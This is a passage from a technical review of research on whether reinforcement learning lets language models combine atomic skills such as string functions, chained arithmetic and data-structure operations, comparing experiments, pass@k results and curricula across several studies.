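One of the published examples asks for `func_10(func_14(func_2(x)))` with the input `htoek`. Removing the vowels gives `htk`, doubling each character gives `hhttkk`, and alternating lower and upper case gives `hHtTkK`. The three models answered as follows:

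- A model trained only by rejection fine-tuning applied a single function and answered `hToEk`.
- The model trained with reinforcement learning on Level 1 removed the vowels and alternated the case but left out the doubling, which gave `hTk`.
- The model trained with reinforcement learning on Level 2 got the right answer, but not by a direct route. It first doubled the characters of the original string, vowels included, and then went back and applied the functions in the correct order.

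Atomic errors could have increased without the model getting worse at single functions. The classification counts an error as atomic only if the model has handled the structure correctly, so it doesn't count one when the model ignores two functions out of three. Longer combinations also produce inputs unlike the strings of 3 to 10 characters used in the first stage of training. For example, if one function doubles a ten-character string, the next has to work on twenty characters.

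These error types are better evidence of a change in behaviour than accuracy alone, because a model that only became more careful with single functions would also score higher but would still ignore the others. The classification depends on one automatic judge, and such judges can miss faulty reasoning, though checking whether an answer mentions all three functions is easier than checking every step of a mathematical proof.

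### Transfer to an arithmetic game

Collecting combined problems for every subject would be impractical, so Yuan and colleagues tested whether practice with strings would help on a different task, Countdown. In Countdown, the model must use given integers to build an expression that equals a target. For example, it can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. The level is the number of integers given, starting at Level 2.

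The test compared four models, none of which had been trained with reinforcement learning on Countdown. It had 128 problems per level, and each model answered every problem 32 times.

| Atomic skills from fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning on strings | Accuracy on Countdown Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strings only | Levels 1 and 2 | failed completely |
| Strings and Countdown | none | about 17% |
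| Strings and Countdown | Level 1 | about 20% |
| Strings and Countdown | Levels 1 and 2 | about 35% |

At Level 4, the last model reached about 6%, while the others were near zero. Practice on single string functions made little difference, so the improvement seems to depend on practising combinations. Yuan and colleagues infer that the ability to combine skills carried over to Countdown, but only because the model already had the atomic skills for it. They suggest that something similar could explain why training on logic puzzles improved performance in mathematics in an earlier project, Logic-RL. Large models already have many atomic skills in mathematics and programming, and practice at combining skills elsewhere may help them use these skills.

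The doubling of accuracy is striking, but the first row of the table is a less informative control than it appears. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can add and subtract, so its total failure on three-number puzzles is surprising. Fine-tuning only on string functions may have damaged its ability to answer other kinds of question, or to use the answer format Countdown requires. In that case, the Countdown fine-tuning may have taught it the format as well as the atomic skills.

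It is also unclear how new combining skills was to the model on this task. In the preprint's abstract, Yuan and colleagues say that the model had never trained on any compositional problems in the target task. In the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they say only that it had never trained on them with reinforcement learning, which leaves open whether it trained on some during fine-tuning. Arithmetic with three numbers is also common in ordinary text, unlike `func_16`, so Llama's pretraining data would have included plenty of it.

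### How new were the combinations?

The starting model already had a high pass@k on Level 2 problems, so GRPO had correct answers to reinforce from the beginning. The improvement at Level 2 is therefore compatible with reweighting.

Reinforcement learning can fail without that initial success. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of string task with a much smaller model and applied reinforcement learning directly to five-function chains. The model never sampled a correct answer, so it never received any reward.

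Reweighting explains less at Level 3 and above, because the second stage included no problems at those levels. The formula for ideal reweighting describes how the probabilities of different answers should change for each training problem separately, and it doesn't cover problems outside the training set. The model must have generalised to those problems through the weights that all problems share.

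Qu takes the study to show that reweighting alone cannot explain all the gains from reinforcement learning. This is right if reweighting means making rewarded answers more frequent, since no Level 5 answer earned a reward. But Yue and colleagues claim that the trained model's solutions already had some probability under the starting model, and the string experiment does not refute that. The starting model occasionally solved problems at Levels 3 and 4, even if some of those successes were lucky, so calling those problems "previously unsolvable" is too strong.

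The meaningless names conceal what each function does but not what nesting means. The prompts are written in Python, and Llama must have seen a great many nested function calls in pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore object that the experiment cannot easily separate learning to combine skills from amplifying patterns of combination that pretraining already supported. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a study of Countdown, did check its starting model for the relevant patterns, and found that the model could write them but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them.

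The first stage of training may even have suppressed an ability that Llama already had. Fine-tuning on 116,000 answers about single functions could easily teach a model to explain one function and stop, as Llama did in more than half of its Level 3 answers. Reinforcement learning on Level 2 would then have partly restored the ability. Yuan and colleagues do not report how well the original Llama handled nested functions when given their definitions, which would help test this explanation. If the ability had only been suppressed, though, several rounds of fine-tuning on correct two-function answers should have restored much of it. That fine-tuning raised Level 2 accuracy to only 15%, which is some evidence against the explanation.

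These objections do not overturn the finding about generalisation. Training with outcome rewards on two-function problems made the model much better at combining functions it had never combined in training, and at combining more of them at once. Even if the model knew nesting from pretraining, it could not reliably nest these functions before this training, and practising them one at a time did not change that. The experiment is also a clear exception to the pattern in which the starting model catches up when given enough attempts, at least when the number of attempts is around a thousand.

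Whether this produced a "genuinely new" skill depends on what counts as new. The model gained a skill if a skill is something it can do reliably. But if a new skill must have had zero probability beforehand, no experiment based on a finite number of samples, including this one, could show that the model gained one.

The claim that atomic skills are enough for reinforcement learning is harder to defend. Yuan and colleagues describe these skills as sufficient for reinforcement learning to unlock combinations, but do not claim that they are strictly necessary, since a model might conceivably learn the skills and their combinations at the same time. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), which studies questions that combine a model's stored knowledge with information in the prompt, concludes that reinforcement learning produces new strategies only if the model has mastered the atomic skills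 first. But in *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found no improvement on chained arithmetic problems when fine-tuning had covered the individual skills but included no two-part examples. They describe their result as "in tension" with the string experiment. Their reinforcement learning began with problems of three to five parts, whereas Yuan and colleagues began with pairs of functions that the model could already sometimes combine correctly.

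## The case that the answer depends on what the model can already sample

A third view is that whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities depends on how often the starting model already solves the task. On this view, both camps are right about their own experiments, because their starting models differed in this respect. If the model already solves a task fairly often, reinforcement learning mostly makes its existing solutions more likely. If the model solves it only occasionally, training can make it solve problems that were previously out of practical reach. If it never samples a success, training does nothing.

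Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this idea by pretraining a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on synthetic word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then running GRPO on several ranges of difficulty. A solution counted only if every step was correct. On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose when the GRPO problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model could still sometimes solve in 128 attempts. The gains disappeared when the GRPO problems were much harder. The paper calls the productive range the model's "edge of competence".

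They also varied the share of pretraining data that consisted of simple problems set in a second kind of story. When that share was 0.1% or less, later reinforcement learning on that kind of story failed. At 1% it worked, even for problems with 20 operations.

### Choosing a strategy and getting better at it

To look more closely at what changes during training, Krishnamurthy and colleagues used arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around after 10, so 7 + 5 = 1. They replaced the numbers in each problem with shuffled symbols such as `e7` to limit how much the model could rely on mathematics it already knew. In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the operations and the result and must find the starting number.

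Both types of problem can be solved by forward or backward reasoning. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which is easy for evaluation problems, but for inversion problems it means carrying an unknown x through every step and solving an equation at the end. Backward reasoning starts from the result and undoes one operation at a time, which is easy for inversion problems and awkward for evaluation problems.

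Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with 2 to 5 operations. Some copies saw only forward solutions, some only backward solutions, and some a random mixture. GRPO then trained them with an outcome reward, either on new problems of the same length or on problems with 6 to 9 operations. The table gives pass@1 on problems with 6 to 9 operations, in percent:

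| Strategy in fine-tuning | Test problems | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 operations | After training on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Both | Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

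They explain these results by two processes. In one, strategy selection, the model learns which of its strategies suits which problem. The mixed model at first used its strategies more or less at random, but after about 40 training steps it used forward reasoning for evaluation problems and backward reasoning for inversion problems. Zhao and colleagues saw less flexibility in *Echo Chamber*, where models converged on one style for everything.

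In strategy improvement, the model gets better at carrying out a strategy it already has. The backward-only model had no other strategy to switch to, yet its score on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. This happened only when the training problems were longer than those used in fine-tuning.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute the mixed model's gains mainly to choosing the right strategy more often, but their figures suggest that getting better at carrying out the strategies mattered about as much. If the mixed model could initially carry out each strategy as well as the single-strategy models could, always choosing the right one would have taken it from 47% to about 70%. The other 26 points would then have come from carrying out the strategies better.

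No model acquired a strategy missing from its fine-tuning data. The forward-only model stayed at 11% on inversion problems and the backward-only model at 12% on evaluation problems, while guessing among the 11 possible answers would give 9%. Even random guessing would have earned rewards often, since a group of eight guesses contains at least one correct answer 53% of the time. The models probably failed to learn because most of the rewarded answers were lucky and contained no reasoning worth reinforcing. So for the conditional view, "what the model can sample" has to mean valid solutions, not just correct answers.

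### Longer chains from two-part examples

The same study also tests composition by chaining several problems together, so that the answer to one part supplies a number in the next. For instance, in part one, an unknown number times 5 might equal 5, so the number is 1. In part two, another unknown plus the answer to part one equals 1, so the final answer is 0.

One version of the model was fine-tuned on two-part chains, with one operation in each part, as well as ordinary evaluation and inversion problems. The other was fine-tuned only on the ordinary problems. Both were then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts, with one or two operations in each.

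The version that had seen two-part chains improved substantially on longer ones, but the other did not improve at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's ability to combine skills and extend it to harder problems, but does not teach that ability from scratch.

### Measuring the parts and the whole separately

Qu proposes taking two measurements before training. The first, full-solution support, is how readily the model samples complete correct solutions within a feasible number of attempts. It is closely related to coverage, the probability that a model gives to good answers, which *The Coverage Principle* describes as necessary and sufficient for some kinds of further training to succeed. The second, "atomic primitive coverage", is whether the model can perform each atomic skill separately, when told which one to use and given the right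 input. Qu scores a problem by the required skill the model performs least reliably, because one unreliable step can ruin the whole solution.

The two measurements define three regimes:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Atomic skills | What to expect from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Common enough to sample | Reliable | Large gains at pass@1, small gains at large k |
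| Composition-limited | Rare or never seen | Reliable | Gains at both if some rollouts earn reward, otherwise none |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or never seen | At least one missing | Little or no gain until the model learns the missing skill |

A model might also solve the full task often while failing the tests of its parts. Qu treats this as a sign of a problem with the measurement. For example, the model may be solving the task in some other way, or may have memorised the answers. The boundaries between the regimes depend on how many rollouts the training run will use, because that determines what counts as rare.

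Qu suggests using a handoff curve to find where a chain breaks down. The experimenter gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures H(t), the probability that it completes the rest correctly. H(0) is the ordinary success rate. If H(t) is much larger than H(0), the model may have trouble putting the solution together by itself.

In the ten-step task from the first section, where the model makes each correct choice with probability 0.1, H(0) is 10^-10, H(8) is 0.01 and H(9) is 0.1. A few hundred rollouts would give a rough estimate of H(8) and H(9). One could also estimate H(0) without seeing a complete success, by measuring the probability of each correct choice separately, always after a correct beginning, and multiplying the results.

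However, the curve rises steeply in this example simply because fewer unreliable steps remain, so a large gap does not prove that the difficulty lies in combining the steps. Qu therefore suggests comparing different kinds of help, such as telling the model which operation comes next or giving it only the current intermediate result.

### Two operations on five digits

Qu tested the two main measurements with the pair of string operations from the first section. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, ignoring any carry. Starting from 47120, F followed by G gives 71204 and then 01204, while G followed by F gives 77120 and then 71207. Each problem is a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G. A program checks every intermediate string, so a model cannot earn reward by guessing only the final answer.

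After the three small models had mastered both operations separately, some copies also saw 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences before reinforcement learning. All of them had the same 150 GRPO updates. The results are percentages on 150 held-out problems, with the figures after training averaged over three runs:

| Model | Mixed examples | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
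|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 47.6 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8 | 97.9 | 63.3 | 99.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 | 31.1 | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2 | 86.8 | 53.3 | 97.1 |

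The rows for Qwen3-1.7B show all three outcomes in one model. With no mixed examples, it learned nothing. With 100, RL raised pass@64 by 30 points, so the model learned to solve many problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. With 300, it could solve most problems within 64 attempts even before RL, and the gain was larger at pass@1, as the reweighting view predicts.

Only 22 different sequences of two to four operations contain both F and G, so most of the 150 test problems must repeat a sequence with different digits. Unlike the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, this one doesn't test whether practice on short combinations carries over to longer ones.

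Gemma-3-1B was the only model that improved without mixed examples. Qu later found in the logs that, before training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples. At that rate, a set of 150 problems would contain no solved problem 64% of the time, so Gemma's zero on the test problems was unsurprising even though it had some correct answers to learn from. But this explanation came after the fact, and the planned measurement had not distinguished Gemma from the models that failed to improve.

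Other evidence suggests that the starting point matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that pass@1024 most often fell after training, especially in mathematics, while large gains generally appeared where the starting model rarely succeeded. On `boxnet`, a puzzle on which Wu and colleagues also found gains, a model trained on mathematics rose from 34% to 51%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared two ways of training the same partly pretrained model on grade-school mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

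### An operation that works only inside chains

Qu also trained copies that learned F separately but saw G only in mixed sequences. After 300 such examples, these copies still failed almost every test of G by itself, with accuracies of 0%, 0% and 1%. Yet they occasionally used G correctly in a longer sequence, and reinforcement learning built on those successes:

| Model | Accuracy on G alone | pass@1 before | pass@1 after |
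|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0.3% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0.1% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

With only 100 mixed examples, all three stayed at zero.

These results don't fit the three regimes well. The copies scored low on both measurements, so they should have been acquisition-limited, but they improved considerably. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing atomic skills adds predictive power beyond full-solution support.

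One possible explanation is that practising F alone taught the models to respond to any single-operation prompt by moving the first digit to the end. They would then have learned G only as a step in the middle of a sequence. Kong and colleagues found something similar with string functions. When a model lacked certain atomic skills, they could restore those skills only by training it on composites that contained them, not by training it on the skills in isolation.

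Learning G separately still helped a lot. After the same 300 mixed examples, and before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B solved 75.1% of problems if it had already learned G and 0.3% if it had not. So a model that already has the atomic skills can learn much faster from examples of composites, even though testing those skills in isolation may not show what the model can do in context.

### Why the string-function experiment came out differently

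Yuan and colleagues got a model to combine functions without including any combinations in fine-tuning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could not do the same with chained arithmetic, and Qu succeeded with only one of three models. This is most likely because the starting models differed in how often they sampled correct combinations.

The starting model in the string experiment already had a high pass@k on pairs of functions. If a model solved a problem one time in ten, 81% of its groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one success. Qu's two Qwen models produced no successes in 9,600 attempts each on the test problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began reinforcement learning on problems with at least three parts. A model that could sometimes link two parts might almost never have linked four.

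Shin and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They used 21 of the string functions and the reinforcement learning settings that Yuan and colleagues had released. Their small model had been trained on every possible pair of functions, but it still scored zero after direct reinforcement learning on chains of five. With a short round of fine-tuning on five-function examples first, it scored 19.2% with half as much sampling. The outcome can therefore depend on where the model starts, even when the functions and algorithm are the same.

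This explanation of the conflict is still an inference, because the experiments also differ in other ways. Yuan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is several times larger than the models in the two later studies. It was probably already familiar with nested function calls. The model also learned the functions from its own written answers, which may have preserved more of its general ability than training on the fixed solution templates that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used.

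The reward differed too. Guesses often earn reward in arithmetic modulo 11, so the version that failed to improve probably received some. It may have failed because it had too few valid solutions among the lucky guesses, rather than because it had no successes at all.

The KL penalty is a less likely cause. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 and Yuan and colleagues used no penalty, but the formula for ideal reweighting allows very large gains even at 0.05. Repeating the failed arithmetic experiment with two-part chains at the start of reinforcement learning would be a more direct test. If the model sometimes solves those chains correctly, then under the conditional view it should improve.

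### Sampling a model to predict what training will do

Sampling a model many times before training helps somewhat in predicting how well it will do afterwards. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied reinforcement learning to models at different stages of pretraining and found that those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. But the evidence gives several reasons not to treat the samples as an upper limit on what training could bring out, even when none of them succeed.

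A check with too few samples can miss rare successes that a model could learn from. With no successes in 9,600 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the average success rate is about 1 in 3,200. Gemma solved six training prompts in 128,000 attempts, which is about one success in 21,000 if it solved each prompt only once, and that was apparently enough for it to learn from. A useful check would therefore need at least as many samples as the planned training run, and would need to include the training prompts as well as a separate test set.

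Even if a model's true success rate on the target task is zero, it may still learn the task, because training can include other problems. Prakash and Buvanesh (*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, 2025) trained a model to find paths through graphs. On large graphs it never sampled a correct answer, and four reinforcement learning methods failed. When they added suitable smaller graphs to the training set, the model learned to solve the large ones with an ordinary outcome reward. A little fine-tuning can have a similar effect, as it did for Qwen3-1.7B with the hundred mixed examples.

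Tests of the atomic skills don't set a reliable limit either, because models that failed G in isolation later used it in complete solutions.

Lucky guesses can also inflate the result, especially in arithmetic modulo 11, where 64 guesses would almost always include the correct answer. Qu's program avoids this by checking the intermediate steps.

A failed search therefore supports only the narrow prediction that reinforcement learning is unlikely to work on similar prompts with a similar number of rollouts and no help from easier problems or worked examples. Ruling out more requires trying the training methods that provide such help.

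## Is combining skills a skill of its own?

A model might rarely combine skills correctly because its small error rates on the individual skills compound into a large one. It might also lack an ability that only combinations require, such as carrying an intermediate result into the next step.

If chains fail only because errors in their steps multiply, practising the steps alone is enough to make whole chains reliable. This would fit the reweighting view, because training would only have made existing skills more reliable. But if combining skills takes an ability of its own, practising the steps alone will leave many composites unsolved. That ability would be the obvious candidate for a new skill that reinforcement learning teaches, although the starting model might already have it in a weak form.

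### Chains score below the product of their parts

On the chained GSM8K problems from the first section, Motwani and colleagues' model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved about half as many chains of two as multiplication predicts, and about a third as many chains of three. For chains of four and five, multiplication predicts 47% and 39%, but the model scored 6.70% and 3.57%.

The formula accounts for this shortfall at step j with σ_j, the horizon-dependent reliability. Working backwards from the scores gives σ values of 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64 for the second to fifth problems. The value of 0.51 means that a model that has solved the first problem gets the second right only about 42% of the time, compared with 83% for single problems.

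One of the published answers shows this kind of failure. The model correctly works out that Peter pays $20, so the next problem should begin with Fred making 20 gallons of root beer. Instead, the model divides 20 by 4 for no good reason and has Fred make 5 gallons.

However, σ is just the ratio between the observed and predicted scores, so it would fit any data and doesn't identify a cause. Some of the shortfall may come from harder arithmetic. In the GSM8K chains, the earlier answer replaces a number in the next problem, which changes that problem's solution and can make its numbers larger or more awkward. Motwani and colleagues avoided this in a second experiment, which used problems from the MATH dataset. There they rewrote a number as an expression involving the earlier answer, but kept its value the same. The shortfall on pairs almost disappeared (all figures are percentages):

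| Model and problems | Single problems | Pairs, predicted by multiplication | Pairs, observed | Pairs, after training on chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 82.8 | 68.5 | 35.1 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 78.0 | 60.8 | 11.8 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 74.0 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 56.6 |

The MATH experiment also used a larger model, so it is unclear whether the unchanged numbers made the difference. Its chains of three still scored 29.4%, below the predicted 40.5%. But the size of the shortfall varies a lot between models and tasks, and training on chains helped much more in the two cases where the shortfall was large.

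### Practising chains or practising single problems

Motwani and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model with a curriculum, an ordering of training problems from short chains to long ones. It had 200 steps of reinforcement learning on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to five, always with an outcome reward. They compared it with three models that used the same amount of compute on only single problems, only chains of five, or a random mixture of all five lengths. The table gives accuracy in percent by chain length:

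| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.79 | 35.06 | 20.07 | 6.70 | 3.57 |
| Single problems only | 86.80 | 37.14 | 21.43 | 6.70 | 3.87 |
| Chains of five only | 82.71 | 43.36 | 20.41 | 3.22 | 1.49 |
| Random mixture | 82.80 | 12.66 | 2.04 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Curriculum | 85.97 | 58.51 | 36.39 | 18.77 | 9.82 |

Training on single problems improved accuracy on pairs about as much as multiplying single-problem accuracies would predict. Single-problem accuracy rose from 82.79% to 86.80%. If σ stayed the same, that should have raised pair accuracy to about 38.5%, and the measured pair accuracy was 37.14%. Even with perfect accuracy on single problems, a model with the original σ would have solved only 51% of pairs. The model trained on the curriculum solved 58.51% of pairs while still getting 14% of single problems wrong, so the curriculum must have improved something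 other than single-problem accuracy.

The other two comparisons are weaker evidence about whether combining is a separate skill, because both models practised chains. Training only on chains of five raised accuracy on pairs but lowered it on the chains of five themselves. This fits a theorem by Motwani and colleagues that starting at full length takes exponentially more samples than a curriculum. Training on the mixture lowered accuracy on pairs from 35% to 13%. This is harder to explain, because their theory predicts only that the mixture should learn more slowly than the curriculum, so that run may have had some other problem.

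Motwani and colleagues also tested chains of six, seven and eight problems, longer than any in training. As the number of attempts per problem rose to 128, the model trained on single problems soon scored no better than the starting model, while the curriculum model stayed well ahead of both. They conclude that the curriculum opened up reasoning paths that were "previously inaccessible", but 128 attempts are too few to support that conclusion. The starting model also solved a third of pairs, so it could already carry an answer from one problem to the next. The curriculum made it do so more reliably and over longer chains.

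The curriculum also improved accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.20% to 69.20%, compared with 66.20% after reinforcement learning on single GSM8K problems. On AIME 2024 it rose from 5.10% to 10.52%, compared with 6.88% after training on single problems. AIME has only 30 problems, so the curriculum's gain is an increase from about 1.5 to 3.2 problems per attempt. On AIME 2025, the two models scored nearly the same, with 3.02% for the curriculum model and 2.71% for the model trained on single problems.

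If tracking intermediate values is the skill that improved, it should also help outside mathematics. Hash-hop, a test in which models follow shuffled links between random strings, comes closest to testing this directly. The score rose from 15.98% to 18.73% after the curriculum and fell to 14.76% after training on single problems. On propositional logic puzzles, the curriculum raised accuracy from 22.90% to 47.10%, while training on single problems lowered it to 12.40%. Accuracy on a set of geometry puzzles fell slightly, from 3.70% to 2.60%. These results mostly fit the explanation, though the Hash-hop gain is small for a task that is almost entirely following links.

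### Repeating, switching and merging operations

He and colleagues tried to separate the demands that composites make. They draw each task as a graph in which every node is one use of a skill, and an arrow connects two nodes when the second needs the first one's result. This gives three kinds of composite:

- **Single-skill chains** repeat one operation. The model might insert a series of numbers into a list, so the only added difficulty is staying correct for many steps.
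- **Multi-skill chains** mix insertions and deletions, so the model also has to switch between operations.
- **Branch-merge graphs** split into branches whose results the model later has to combine.

The chains used five data structures: arrays, binary search trees, Bloom filters, hashmaps and heaps. For branching, the model had to build a segment tree, which repeatedly halves a list and records facts about each part, including the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. In the list [1, 3, 4, −2], the best run within either half sums to 4. The best run overall, 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, crosses the middle, so the model has to go back to the results from both halves and combine them.

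He and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on composites. Each copy trained for 30 GRPO steps, with 128 prompts per step and 5 rollouts per prompt. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30. For chains, the length is both the initial size of the data and the number of operations.

Practising single operations helped only a little on single-skill chains and little or not at all on multi-skill chains, where the model still performed much like the starting model as the number of switches between insertion and deletion grew. The contrast was greatest for segment trees. Both copies and the starting model were almost perfect on the separate operations, but the accuracy of the copy trained on those operations soon fell to nearly zero on the full task as the lists got longer. The copy trained on composites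 did much better, although its accuracy also dropped steeply with length.

Training on composites carried over to single operations better than the reverse. The copy trained on composites did about as well on single operations as the copy trained only on those. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same asymmetry on multi-skill chains.

The amount of practice could help explain why composites taught the parts so well. Both copies had the same number of training steps, but a ten-operation composite exercises an operation ten times in each rollout. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the failures on segment trees, where the model had little left to learn about the parts.

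The results of Kong and colleagues on restoring missing string functions point the same way.

However, training on composites helped much less with operations the composites did not contain. When He and colleagues trained a model to build binary search trees, its accuracy improved only modestly on KD-trees, which also require splitting points along a chosen dimension. Training directly on KD-trees worked much better.

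### Compounding errors and unfamiliar inputs

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on how often a model fails. Take a "situation" to mean a skill together with the input the model must apply it to. Let q(c) be how often situation c occurs in atomic practice, and let ε be the model's error rate over those situations. Let μ_t(c) be how often c occurs at step t of a composite when every earlier step was correct. For a composite with T steps,

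P(failure) ≤ C × ε

where C is the largest value, over all situations c, of [μ_1(c) + … + μ_T(c)] / q(c).

The proof starts from the fact that a composite can fail only if the model makes a first mistake at some step. The probability of failure is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of a mistake at each step. In this sum, each situation's error rate is weighted by how often the situation occurs in composites. That weight is at most C × q(c), so the sum is at most C × ε.

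As long as the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake, C is at least T. It equals T when practice contains the same mix of situations as the composites. With ten steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound then limits the failure rate to 10%, which is ordinary error compounding. But if some situation is twenty times rarer in practice than in the composites, C is at least 200, and the bound guarantees nothing because it exceeds 100%. He et al. call this mismatch coverage shift.

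Their worst case is a chain that inserts the numbers 1 to T, in order, into an empty list. With T = 10, suppose the model always gets the first nine insertions right and the tenth wrong. Its average accuracy per insertion is 90%, and multiplying that over ten insertions gives a predicted success rate of 35% for the whole chain, but the model fails every time.

This example makes a shortfall weaker evidence for a separate skill of combining. Even if a step is no harder inside a longer task than on its own, as the bound assumes, chains can score far below the product of their parts. They may keep leading the model to inputs that it handles badly. If so, practising single operations on the inputs that arise in composites should fix much of the problem. This might explain the shortfall on the GSM8K chains, which put unusual numbers into familiar problems. Giving the model each altered problem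 separately would test this.

Segment trees are harder to explain this way. When two branches are ready, the model has to choose which one to work on, a choice it never faces when it practises the operations alone. Making this choice is probably the best candidate in these experiments for an ability that the composite task requires but none of its parts do.

The reasoning for the opposite direction is simpler. If a mistake at the first step always ruins the composite, a model that solves 80% of composites must get at least 80% of first steps right. It should then do well on single operations that resemble those first steps, again assuming that an operation is equally hard in both settings. That assumption can fail, since Qu's models occasionally used operation G correctly in sequences while failing it almost every time on its own.

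He and colleagues also ran a pilot on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model turns a user's request into calls to software functions. They trained one copy of the model on 300 requests that needed a single call, and another on 300 that needed several. The first copy did poorly on requests that needed several calls, while the second did well on both kinds.

This is weaker evidence about combining skills than it seems. A typical request in the benchmark is for the weather in several cities, and no call depends on another's result, so such tasks are not composites in the sense used here. The first copy may just have learned to write one call and stop, since that was always the right answer in its training.

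### Mathematical skills that did not combine

*OMEGA* tested whether reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately would help with problems that need both. For each pair of skills, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 500 problems for each skill and none that needed both. It often improved greatly on the single-skill problems. On problems about rotating polygons, for example, accuracy rose nearly 70 points from 13%. Accuracy on problems that needed both skills rose much less, if at all.

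| Skills practised | Combined problems before | Combined problems after |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no letter keeping its place, and matrix rank | 30% | 38% |
| Polygon rotation and pattern matching | 5% | 20% |
| Two unrelated skills, tested on the first combination | 30% | 12% |
| Two unrelated skills, tested on the second combination | 5% | 2% |

The first two rows are the best results. A third pair, greatest common divisors and roots of polynomials, showed no improvement. Each combination had only 20 to 50 test problems, so a gain of 8 points means at most about four more problems solved.

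The model was not always reliable at the individual skills either. Its score on pattern matching rose from 6% to only 22%. Multiplying that by its score of about 83% on polygon rotation gives 18%, close to the 20% it scored on problems combining the two. So there is no sign that combining this pair of skills added difficulty, although the product is only a rough estimate of the expected score when problems don't consist of two separate steps.

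Some of the combined problems also seem to need more than the two practised skills. In one example, the model trains on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and on finding the real roots of a polynomial. In the test problem, it must find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so finding the real roots of both polynomials would not reveal it. The model has to factorise the polynomials or adapt the method for integers, and it could fail because it lacks one of those techniques.

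*OMEGA* therefore gives good evidence that practising mathematical skills separately is often not enough for a model to learn to combine them, though Yuan and colleagues pointed out that the training did not reward combining them.

### What a model should learn before it practises combining

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, which the ICLR 2026 conference lists under an earlier title, *From Atomic to Composite*, compares different ways of preparing a model. The researchers invented 10,000 biographies for the model to memorise and another 10,000 to supply in prompts. The two atomic skills are recalling memorised facts and using facts given in the prompt, and composite questions need both. For instance, to find the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor, the model might read the editor's name in the prompt, then recall who the partner is and what they do.

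The tests had three levels. The first used sequences of relations, such as "business partner, then occupation", that also appeared in the composite training questions. The second used new sequences of familiar relations. The third included at least one relation that no training question had used. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percent:

| Training | Familiar sequences | New sequences | Unfamiliar relations |
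|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the two atomic skills | 35.18 | 28.20 | 24.07 |
| The same skills, with reinforcement learning on the atomic skills | 28.43 | 28.34 | 27.89 |
| The same skills, with reinforcement learning on composites | 73.11 | 60.85 | 50.87 |
| Fine-tuning on composites only | 90.30 | 76.25 | 18.41 |
| Fine-tuning on atomic skills and composites together | 80.14 | 62.90 | 43.25 |

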